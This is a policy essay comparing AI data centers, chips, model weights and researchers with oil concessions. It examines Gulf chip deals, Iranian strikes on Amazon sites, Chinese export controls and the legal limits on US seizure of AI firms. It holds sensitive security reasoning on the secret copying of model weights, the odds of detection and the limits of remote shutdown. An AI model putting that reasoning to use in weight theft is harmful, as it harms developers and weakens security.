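On May 15, 2025, the US and UAE presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. G42 is an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. The governments reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies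 and other approved providers.

The UAE also reached a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Lawfare. G42 would get 20% of them, and American companies with data centers in the UAE would get the rest. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's share gives some idea of how much the host gets without seizing anything, though one-fifth of the chips isn't the same as one-fifth of the rent.

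The chips came slowly because older rules still required a license for each sale. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the first large approvals on November 19, 2025. G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, could each buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuing checks.

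Thirty-five thousand chips fill a data center of about 100 megawatts. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that American officials approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch.

Selling chips in batches protects the supplier much as building in stages protected the chemical companies that Theodore Moran studied, because a host that seized the first 35,000 chips would lose all the later ones. In the Thomas and Worrall contract, too, the host keeps its word because most of the benefits are still to come.

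### The July 2026 rule

A new Commerce Department rule then moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing American allies. The rule took effect on July 10, 2026, and appeared in the Federal Register on July 14. Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access to the best American AI technology for the Emirati government and G42.

The rule itself is narrower than that description suggests. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE and then exempts a list of approved buyers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise describes access as limited to approved entities. The list has three groups:

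- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can buy without a license. The exemption doesn't extend to state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries can do the same: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do so until April 6, 2027. To stay on the list after that, they must have become American companies or apply again.

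Anyone else can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department also says it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati AI investment company.

The rule removes much of the control over approved buyers that the November licenses gave Washington. Those licenses limited Chinese customers' remote access to chips in the UAE, but Just Security points out that the limits no longer apply where no license is needed. It also thinks Washington got very little in return. It suspects that the administration wanted to reward the UAE for its support in the war with Iran, and that the financial ties between Sheikh Tahnoun and the Trump family may have contributed to the decision. Officials in a home state, like those in a host state, may not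 weigh costs and benefits as their country would.

The rule gives the Emirati government close to a steady supply of replacement chips, which in theory makes seizure tempting. But a government that can order chips from Nvidia has little reason to take them from Microsoft. A later American administration could also rewrite the regulation behind the approvals, and Just Security expects the decision to be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes.

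In the 1970s, host governments demanded shares in foreign oil companies as a condition of letting them stay. Emirati officials have reportedly promised the reverse for G42, the country's leading AI company. It would become mostly American-owned and come under closer American oversight, apparently so that it can keep buying equipment.

### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers

War has done more damage to Gulf data centers than any host government has. After American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American troops. In early March it hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

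In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) covers Iran's account of that attack.

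Amazon announced in September that it could not recover the data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centers that can run independently. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the company as saying that most customers had been able to resume work in other regions using backups or copies. Amazon plans to replace the damaged equipment.

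Amazon's customers in the Gulf moved their work to its data centers elsewhere, much as BP's customers switched to other countries' oil in 1951 when Iran's was cut off. A host government that closed a similar site could expect its customers to leave too. The comparison is weaker for AI because most of the work in the Gulf was ordinary cloud computing, which Amazon had room for elsewhere, and spare AI chips are much harder to find.

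The UAE is now redesigning its single large campus as a network of sites around the country, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times. Officials are considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for military data, and air defenses. The first phase will go ahead with some added protection. G42 says only that the work is proceeding as planned and that it continually reviews the project's details.

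| Site | Planned | Built so far | Who builds and runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts, starting with the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts | G42 builds it and operates it with American companies |
| Amazon's UAE region | Replacement of damaged equipment | Three zones, one with unrecoverable data | Amazon |
| Amazon's Bahrain region | Replacement of damaged equipment | Effectively offline | Amazon |
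| Humain's sites, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 gigawatts | Some Blackwell chips delivered | Humain, backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund |

Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project whose partners include the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and Japan's SoftBank. G42's data center company, Khazna, has finished the first two buildings and is now testing them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The two buildings account for 4% of the planned five gigawatts. Humain still has to raise most of its money. It was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

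The war has also weakened the Gulf's main attraction, which was speed. An analysis in Just Security, which shares two authors with the Carnegie model of data center costs, assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs apart from computing equipment, and yearly war insurance equal to 0.5% of the capital cost. It describes these assumptions as relatively conservative and still estimates that a data center in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States, whereas the UAE had a small advantage before the war. A host in this position needs new investment too much to risk scaring investors away by seizing the data centers it already has.

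### Could a Gulf government seize the chips?

A Gulf government could seize the chips it hosts, though critics of the Gulf deals have worried mostly that China might get smuggled chips or rent time on them remotely. The UAE's leaders would find seizure easy at first, because an Emirati company builds the campus and owns part of the operation, Emirati utilities serve it, and Emirati security forces surround it.

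The chips' American suppliers could try to shut them down from a distance. A cloud company can close a customer's account at any time. Yew and colleagues, who compare sales of "sovereign AI" with oil concessions, mention that Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service in 2025. But a government that controlled the building could disconnect it from the outside network, so the operator would have to lock accounts and erase data before that happened. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no kill switch.

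Withdrawing software would do damage more slowly. Yew and colleagues note that NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building AI models, is open source, but companies need a license to use it commercially, which starts at $4,500 per chip per year. For 35,000 chips, that is about $158 million a year. A government that had just seized the chips would be unlikely to stop using them because a license had lapsed. But it would lose updates, security fixes and help from Nvidia's engineers, so the chips would become harder to use with newer models. This lowers φ in the calculation over time, in addition to the effect of the chips' aging.

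Staffing may be a bigger problem than software. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workers studied in the country, compared with over half in Singapore and Saudi Arabia and more than 90% in Israel. Many of the UAE's workers could leave after a seizure, as BP's technicians left Abadan in 1951. G42 has its own engineers and some experience running data centers, so φ would not fall to zero.

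A government that seized the campus would also need customers. Under the 2025 announcement, American cloud companies were to use the campus to serve nearly half the world's population, who live within 2,000 miles of it. Those customers buy from Microsoft or Oracle and would not necessarily buy from a government that had expelled those companies. The UAE could use some of the capacity itself. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Mexico survived the boycott after 1938 partly by using its oil at home. But the Emirati agencies would need the models as well as the computing capacity, and even if the government managed to copy model weights stored on the site, the developers would stop updating them.

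Retaliation would cost the UAE far more than one year's rent from one campus. The government depends on the United States for its air defense, its status as a Major Defense Partner, and chips for all its other planned projects. The UAE also has over $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States, according to the Commerce Department, and American courts or officials could freeze some of it. For the UAE in 2026, C is so large that the formula gives a negative threshold, which means seizure would lose money even if the contract gave the country nothing.

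This could change in a crisis. C would be close to zero for a government that expected to lose American protection and chip supplies anyway, as it was for Sri Lanka after Washington had cut off its aid. The threshold would then be 14% for chips without replacements and 27% if the host could also run them as well as the firm. A government at war might also value a year of computing for military use far above its sale price. Most of the remaining risk of seizure lies in such situations.

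### The threat to cut the power

Libya got higher payments in 1970 by threatening to stop production, without taking over any wells. A host government can stop a data center even more easily, because its own utilities supply the electricity.

An interruption costs the owner of the chips more than it costs the owner of an oil field, because idle chips keep aging while oil left in the ground can be sold later. At Bernstein's October prices, a one-gigawatt site written off over six years loses about $16 million to $18 million of value a day whether or not it runs. The host loses mainly power sales and taxes, unless it owns some of the chips. An Emirati shutdown of the Abu Dhabi campus would also hurt G42, an Emirati company with a stake there.

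The threat works only if the firm can't easily go elsewhere, and in that respect the UAE is closer to Iran in 1951 than to Libya in 1970. At the same prices, its first 200 megawatts would lose a little over $3 million a day. The United States hosts nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and at the end of 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach a gigawatt each during 2026. Losing the UAE's 200 megawatts would therefore barely affect the world's supply. If all five gigawatts in the UAE were running and chips were still scarce, its threat would be stronger, especially if its neighbors joined it.

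### Owning a site and controlling it

Governments that buy "sovereign AI" usually want more than a data center in their own country. Yew and colleagues find close parallels between how Nvidia and the large cloud companies describe these sales and how oil companies presented their concessions.

Foreign oil companies used the language of partnership with their host countries. Aramco hired historians and political scientists to present it as a partner in building the Saudi nation. The Iraq Petroleum Company, which had no Iraqi owners, named itself after the country where it worked. American cloud companies now use similar language when they sell "European" sovereign clouds. In 2025 France's digital minister called such arrangements "sovereignty-washing." Amazon and Microsoft can store a customer's data inside the EU and still run the service, decide who has access, and be subject to American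 laws that let US officials demand data.

Yew and colleagues write that BP answered disputes in Iran with formulas for calculating royalties. Negotiators then argued over the numbers in the formulas and no longer over who should control the oil. In the 1970s, when new contracts replaced concessions, producing states gained more formal authority, but a government without the expertise to check a company's operations could exercise little of it. A host government that owned a data center but couldn't read its access logs or inspect its software would be in a similar position.

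Yew and colleagues also look at skills. Oil-producing countries stayed dependent after nationalization partly because their workers had learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery and companies did most of their engineering and research elsewhere. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India. Such training can make a country more capable if the skills transfer to other companies' products, or more dependent on Nvidia if they don't.

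After Saudi Aramco became a state company, it began scoring its suppliers on how many Saudis they trained, how much research they did in the kingdom and how much they paid Saudi employees. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments could score AI suppliers the same way. A host could also use such a score to make a rough estimate of φ for its data centers, since the score would track how much of the work local people could take over.

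The paper describes two ways the analogy with oil fails. Oil companies went to host countries for a resource that was already there, and they paid for it, whereas AI companies say they bring the resource with them. Oil can also be extracted only where it lies, while companies advertise AI as something every country can develop. Yew and colleagues respond that these claims may hide what the suppliers take out of host countries, such as data, electricity and the work of people who label training material.

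Their response is fair, but the difference still weakens the host's position. Saudi Arabia's oil was hard to replace because few countries could produce so much so cheaply. The UAE contributes land, power, capital and fast permits to a data center, and Texas can offer most of that. Foreigners own the part that is hard to replace. Yew and colleagues deal mainly with how companies talk about sovereignty and draw largely on company blogs and announcements, so we learn less from their paper about what contracts allow each side to do.

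Several parties share control of a data center. On the Abu Dhabi campus, G42 owns buildings, American companies help run them, Nvidia supplies chips and software, and the US government decides who may buy the chips. The Emirati government can shut the site down at any time, but it can't keep it up to date alone.

### Retaliation through the supply chain

The Dutch intervention in Nexperia in 2025 showed how much a host can lose when a foreign firm's operations are spread over several countries. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics. At the end of September the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law that allowed the economy minister to block or reverse the company's decisions. The government feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court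 then suspended him.

China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Nexperia made many of its chips in Europe but sent most of them to China for packaging, so the ban stopped those chips from reaching customers. Carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and some cut production. In November the Dutch minister suspended his order after talks with the Chinese government.

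The Dutch government had not even taken ownership of Nexperia. The company's headquarters were in the Netherlands and the law was on the government's side, but the last step of production was in China. This fits the advice to place different stages of production in different countries, which had protected manufacturers from host governments for decades. Data centers also depend on foreign suppliers, but a seized data center could run for a year or two before the lack of new chips became serious. Nexperia's customers felt the loss within weeks because they needed new parts all the time.

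### American states and towns before and after construction

Inside the United States, states and towns are in some ways the host governments. They can't block chip exports or take over a company, but they grant land-use permits, set many of the taxes and influence a data center's connection to the grid. Residents who object to its power use, water use or noise usually complain to these governments first.

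Host governments have the most leverage before construction, when the firm most needs to avoid delay. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs an American data center more than losing the usual state tax breaks, so a town that can hold up a permit for a year has a stronger threat than a state that can withdraw the tax breaks. A statewide moratorium on new data centers, like New York's in 2026, uses the same power to delay. But the firm can still build in another state, so a moratorium may do more to drive away projects than to win concessions.

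After construction, officials can no longer threaten to refuse permission, but they have leverage that hosts of oil fields lacked, because the firm has to buy most of the site again every few years. Epoch AI's cost model sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt data center equipment. A one-gigawatt site that replaces $30 billion of equipment every five years buys about $6 billion a year, so a 6% sales tax would cost the owner about $360 million annually. The legislature could end the exemption at any time, and the owner would then have to decide whether to put its next chips there or elsewhere.

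## Model weights and researchers: assets that can be copied or can leave

Unlike a data center, model weights and researchers can leave the country. A firm can send its weights abroad over a network and delete the local copy, and its staff can resign and fly out. Producer states didn't have this problem with oil, because the reserves stayed in the ground whatever the companies did.

### What a copied model is worth

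Even the biggest models fit on an ordinary hard drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion learned numbers, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An official could copy a firm's secret model of that size and carry it away in a briefcase, and the firm would still have the original.

When Iraq took the Iraq Petroleum Company's northern fields in 1972, the company lost them. If a government copies a model's weights, the firm can still sell the model to everyone else, and it suffers only if the government offers a cheaper version of the service or passes the file to a competitor. Copying the weights therefore doesn't let the government halt the firm's business the way Libya could halt Occidental's in 1970. The government's gain depends on how well it can use the file.

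A government that seized a model's weights would need compute and skilled staff to use them. Customers also pay for much more than weights. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists the other parts of an AI service: software that feeds the model its instructions and handles failures, tools such as web browsers, search systems that supply current information, hardware to answer many users at once, and guarantees about security and reliability. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its hardware capacity. Moonshot had the weights, the engineers who built the model and customers who wanted it, which is more than most governments would have after a seizure.

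A copied model also becomes outdated quickly, because it contains nothing about events after its training ended and competitors keep releasing better ones. Before K3 came out, the best-scoring model that anyone could download was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Zhipu's share price fell 35% between July 15 and 17, the days around K3's release. Taboga warns that other news was moving markets that week, so the fall is only a rough measure of K3's effect.

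The earlier calculation for chips assumed they lose 30% of their earning power each year. Suppose a copied model loses 70% (d = 0.3) and the other values stay as in the base case. With a rent of $100 million, the copy would bring the government $50 million in the first year, $15 million in the second and $4.5 million in the third. All the payments are worth about $68 million today. Retaliation would cost $100 million, so open seizure would lose money even for a government that had received no share of the firm's income. Without retaliation, a 7% share would keep the government cooperating, compared with 14% for chips and 50% for an oil field.

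These figures measure a model's commercial value, but a government may want it for other purposes. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that models like Anthropic's Mythos, which could greatly speed up cyberattacks, have worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own. A government in a conflict might gain more from using such a model for a few months than from any fees it could collect by selling access.

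### Copying weights in secret

A host government could secretly copy a model's weights, whereas it could not take over an oil field without the owner noticing. If the firm never found out, the government would have the model and keep its income from the data center. Offering the government a larger share of the rent would not remove the temptation to copy the weights.

The chance of discovery might deter a government from copying a firm's model weights. Suppose the government receives 10% of a yearly rent of $100 million, and that this $10 million a year is worth $100 million in today's money. Discovery would cost it all of that income plus another $100 million in retaliation. Suppose also that the copy is worth $68 million to the government. It can then expect to gain from copying if the firm's chance of finding out is below about one in three.

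A firm's simplest precaution is to keep its best weights at home and let foreign customers reach the model over the internet. This delays answers by a fraction of a second, but the host country never holds the file. A firm can also put only smaller or older models on foreign servers, where a leak would do less damage. If it needs a strong model abroad, it can encrypt the file and release the key only to chips it has checked. Local staff then never handle a readable copy, and the firm can withhold the key after a dispute. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and a government that controls the building has plenty of time to examine the hardware.

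Training a model abroad is riskier than selling access there, because training puts the newest weights on the host's territory. In late 2024, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND, an American research organization, told the AI policy publication Transformer that he expected weights to be "significantly harder to adequately secure" if firms built abroad. Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project told Transformer he thought that China would find theft "a lot easier," partly because American intelligence agencies can do less to investigate and prevent it in other countries.

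Both men were mainly worried about theft by a third country, and they spoke before Washington attached security conditions to its Gulf chip sales in 2025. Those conditions partly addressed their concern, but the July 2026 rule for the UAE later removed much of the control they gave Washington over approved buyers.

The US government may also start deciding which models American firms can place abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated an advanced AI model as a product under its export rules and described giving someone access to the model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both positions novel. If they stand, an American firm might need a license to install an advanced model in a host country, or even to let customers there use it on servers in Texas.

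### Open-weight models as a substitute

Many governments can get a strong model without seizing one, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and often adapt.

In July 2026 the gap between open and closed models was small. At its release, the open model K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined test of reasoning, coding and knowledge. It ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. The previous best open model, GLM-5.2, had been about five points below the best closed one. American firms soon responded with new models, so the gap has probably widened since.

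Usage has moved the same way. Taboga uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. The share of its traffic handled by closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. Traffic to those models nearly tripled, but use of other models grew much faster. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so they probably switch sooner than a bank or a ministry would.

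A government should therefore value a seized model only for what it can do beyond the best free one. The difference between the best model and the third-best hardly matters for translating documents or answering citizens' questions, but it might matter for finding weaknesses in an enemy's software.

A government would need the same compute and staff to run an open-weight model as a seized one. Taboga thinks only a small share of the organizations that buy AI could turn published weights into a working service. When K3 came out, it produced fewer than 33 tokens (pieces of words) a second, less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5.

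A competitor can copy some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train K3.

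Taboga doubts that distillation can copy everything. A model trained to imitate another is trained only on situations that the original got into, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it goes off course at 1% of steps, it has about a 10% chance of going wrong at least once in a 10-step task, and about a 63% chance in a 100-step task. Firms have also begun to hide the intermediate reasoning that would be the most useful training material. A government that copied the weights would avoid both problems.

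Governments that rely on open models depend on the developers to keep releasing new ones, and many of the strongest open models come from China. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Beijing can't recall models that people have already downloaded, but those models will soon be out of date.

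### Manus and China's draft export controls

Beijing wants to keep Chinese technology from leaving the country, and the case of one company, Manus, did much to shape its rules. Manus, founded by a Chinese entrepreneur in 2022, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks largely by itself. The agent became famous in spring 2025, and that July the company moved to Singapore with its core staff. By mid-December it had yearly revenue of $100 million, according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), and by the end of the month Meta had bought it.

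Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks of the news. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw the deal. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the decision as a one-line statement that named the Manus "project" and no particular legal entity. The law firm O'Melveny reads this as a sign that officials were looking past the company's Singapore registration to the Chinese business behind it.

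Meta obeyed. In June it cut Manus off from its internal data systems and told employees to stop using the product, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition*. In August Manus announced that the sale was off and it was independent again.

O'Melveny concludes that other companies cannot end Chinese scrutiny by moving abroad if their technology, founders or research came from China. But Beijing issued its order about four months after Meta completed the purchase, and reversing the sale of shares cannot make Meta's engineers forget whatever they learned about the product in the meantime.

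Draft rules that China's commerce and science ministries published on October 16, 2026, would control AI technology before it leaves the country. They would add 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The rules would ban companies from exporting the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, or of powerful agents built for defense, critical infrastructure and central government work.

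Other models would need a license. According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗, a model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations of computing, at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained to Xinhua, the state news agency, how the rules would apply to such a model:

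| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a connection to customers' software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Releases the technology as open source | Automatic license or similar |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Ordinary license |

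This is close to what a cautious firm does in a risky host country. Foreigners may buy the service, but the model weights stay at home. China would control less in this respect than the US Commerce Department, which also claims authority over access.

Part of the plan is already in force. The official announcement, 商务部 (2026), requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect. They must register when they sell or license the technology abroad, and when a foreigner becomes its owner or gains control of its owner, as Meta did with Manus. Separate rules on investment abroad, in force since July, cover transfers made by other means. The law firm Zhong Lun's review, *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, says these include technical services and technology exchanged for shares.

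The ministry says the controls should prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software. State media also mention a commercial motive. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites analysts who want to stop core technologies from leaving the country, and one professor who worries that foreigners will "cherry-pick" them.

The largest gap in the draft rules is their exemption for anything already public. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are exempt even though both models exceed two trillion parameters, and so is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten. The controls cover ERNIE 5.0, the closed model from the Chinese search company Baidu. The rules therefore exempt the Chinese models that foreigners can copy most easily. Public comments closed on November 15, and the ministries could still change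 the exemption or the automatic license for open releases.

### Researchers can resign

Governments can't copy researchers and often can't keep them without their consent. When BP's technicians left Iran in 1951, the oil remained. Venezuela's state oil company kept exporting after its mass dismissals. But if an AI company lost its research staff, its model would fall behind within months and nobody would be left to train the next one.

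In the calculation above, researchers therefore strongly affect d, the share of earning power that the asset keeps from year to year. A government that seized only the weights might keep 30% of their earning power each year. If it also kept the staff and had enough chips, it could train a successor model and keep much more of it.

Foreign staff are the most likely to leave, which is a particular problem for the UAE, where few AI workers studied in the country. The United States also depends on people who studied elsewhere. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. About 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. American visa rules therefore affect which country benefits from the training that Chinese universities provide.

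Governments can attract researchers with pay, visas and access to compute. China has also tried to keep them from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. Decree No. 841, in force since September 15, 2026, gives travel limits a clear legal basis. It lets the commerce ministry and other agencies bar a citizen from leaving if that person has broken technology export rules and may have endangered national industrial or technological security, according to *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

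The decree restricts travel by AI staff only if there has been a violation. But if the October draft becomes final, more of what they know will count as restricted technology, and more of them could break the rules by taking a job or selling a company abroad.

Travel limits also give people a reason to leave before the limits apply to them, and they give those already abroad a reason to stay there. Founders may prefer to start their next company in Singapore. A researcher who has to stay can still work for a different employer or put in little effort. A government that took over a laboratory would want new ideas from its staff, and those are hard to force.

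### When AI does more of the research

Researchers' bargaining power depends on how hard they are to replace, and AI has begun to do some of their work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by Claude models, and it has a commercial interest in a high number. The rise over six months is more informative than the exact percentage, provided that the models rated the work the same way throughout.

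Anthropic's August risk report also suggests a large but partial change. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. This is compatible with the other August figure, since research would go about 1.35 times as fast if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before.

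Claude has also improved at choosing what to do next, a large part of a senior researcher's job. Anthropic tested whether it could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI can also check finished research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

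For now this may strengthen the best researchers' position. If one person can direct the work that a whole team used to do, a firm loses more when that person resigns. Less experienced staff, whose tasks Claude can already do, probably have less to bargain with.

Researchers' position would change much more if models could build their successors without people. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, judges that this is not yet possible but may be getting closer. A government that seized the weights of such a model could use it to develop the next one without relying on researchers who might resign or emigrate. Travel bans would matter less, and so would the threat of a walkout, which now helps protect a laboratory from its government.

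The government would still need chips, and the model's original owner could do the same research with its own copy. Whoever had more compute would probably improve the model faster, so a state with few chips would start level with the owner and then fall behind. Rhodium expects American compute in 2030 to be between 3 and 17 times what Chinese firms can use, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls and how many chips China can make.

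## What Washington and Beijing can do to their own AI companies

A country that seized a foreign company's model or laboratory would still depend on outsiders for chips and skilled staff. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, so the main limits on Washington are its own laws and its need for the firms' products.

### Why a home state has a stronger hold

In 1951 BP could leave Iran and supply its customers from Kuwait, but an American AI firm that builds abroad stays under American law. To escape that law, it would have to move its headquarters and ownership, and many of its staff and investors might not follow. It would still need American licenses for its chips, and perhaps a license to move its model weights.

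Oil companies could also ask a stronger state for help. London backed BP's boycott of Iran, and Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment to punish governments that took American property. OpenAI has no stronger state to turn to in a dispute with Washington. Investment treaties do not help either, because only foreign investors can bring claims under them, and OpenAI is an American company.

American firms have to rely on courts, Congress and public opinion instead. C, the cost of retaliation in the earlier calculation, then includes court-ordered payments, lost votes and investors' reluctance to fund the next company. It can be large, but it depends on judges and domestic politics.

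### What each American tool can force a company to do

| Tool | What it can force | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Nothing directly, but officials can refuse to buy except on their own terms | The company can decline the contract |
| Supply-chain designation | The government and its contractors must remove a product from certain systems | The law covers only certain risks and systems, and courts can review the decision |
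| Export controls | The company needs a license before foreigners can get its chips and, since June 2026, perhaps its models | Sales to Americans are mostly outside the rules |
| Defense Production Act | The company must fill government orders before others | It may not cover terms of use the company has refused |
| Equity stake | Nothing, unless the shares come with votes or a veto | The owners normally have to agree |

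Officials can use their power over one thing to obtain another. In August 2025 the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses. The payment resembles an oil royalty. Lawyers questioned whether the deal was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The Defense Production Act, seemingly the most powerful tool, may not let the US government override an AI developer's usage policy. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier turn down a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and the government could reply that a limit on military operations is very different from a payment deadline. No court has decided whether a usage policy counts.

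### The steel seizure and the duty to pay

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution for such an order, and that Truman had neither. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes.

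Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in a separate opinion that later judges have often followed. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes.

A president who wanted to take over an AI company today would need a new law or the owners' consent. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning.

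Even with a law, the government would have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. That usually means market value, and the leading AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government bear part of a coal company's losses from the period when officials controlled its mine during the Second World War. In 1984, in a case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Court held that trade secrets can be property too, so copying a company's secret weights could also require payment. The government seldom has to compensate a business for rules that only make it less profitable.

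Full compensation changes the earlier calculation. Suppose a firm yields a rent of R each year, of which the state receives a share s in tax and the owners keep the rest. A state that seizes the firm has to pay the owners what they lose, which is worth (1−s)R/(1−δ), and it gives up its tax, worth sR/(1−δ). Together these come to

R/(1−δ),

whatever the state's share was. In return it gets φR/(1−δd), which is smaller unless the state can run the firm as well as its owners and keep it up to date. With a rent of $100 million, δ = 0.9, φ = 0.5 and d = 1, the state gives up $1 billion to get $500 million.

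A home state that obeys its constitution therefore can't profit from seizure as an oil host could, so it would need another reason to take over. In this example, control would need a security value of $50 million a year, on top of the income, for the state to break even. If the firm and its security value both shrank by 30% a year after the takeover, perhaps because researchers left, control would have to be worth $320 million in the first year. The state can get some of that control through an order or a license condition, without paying the owners.

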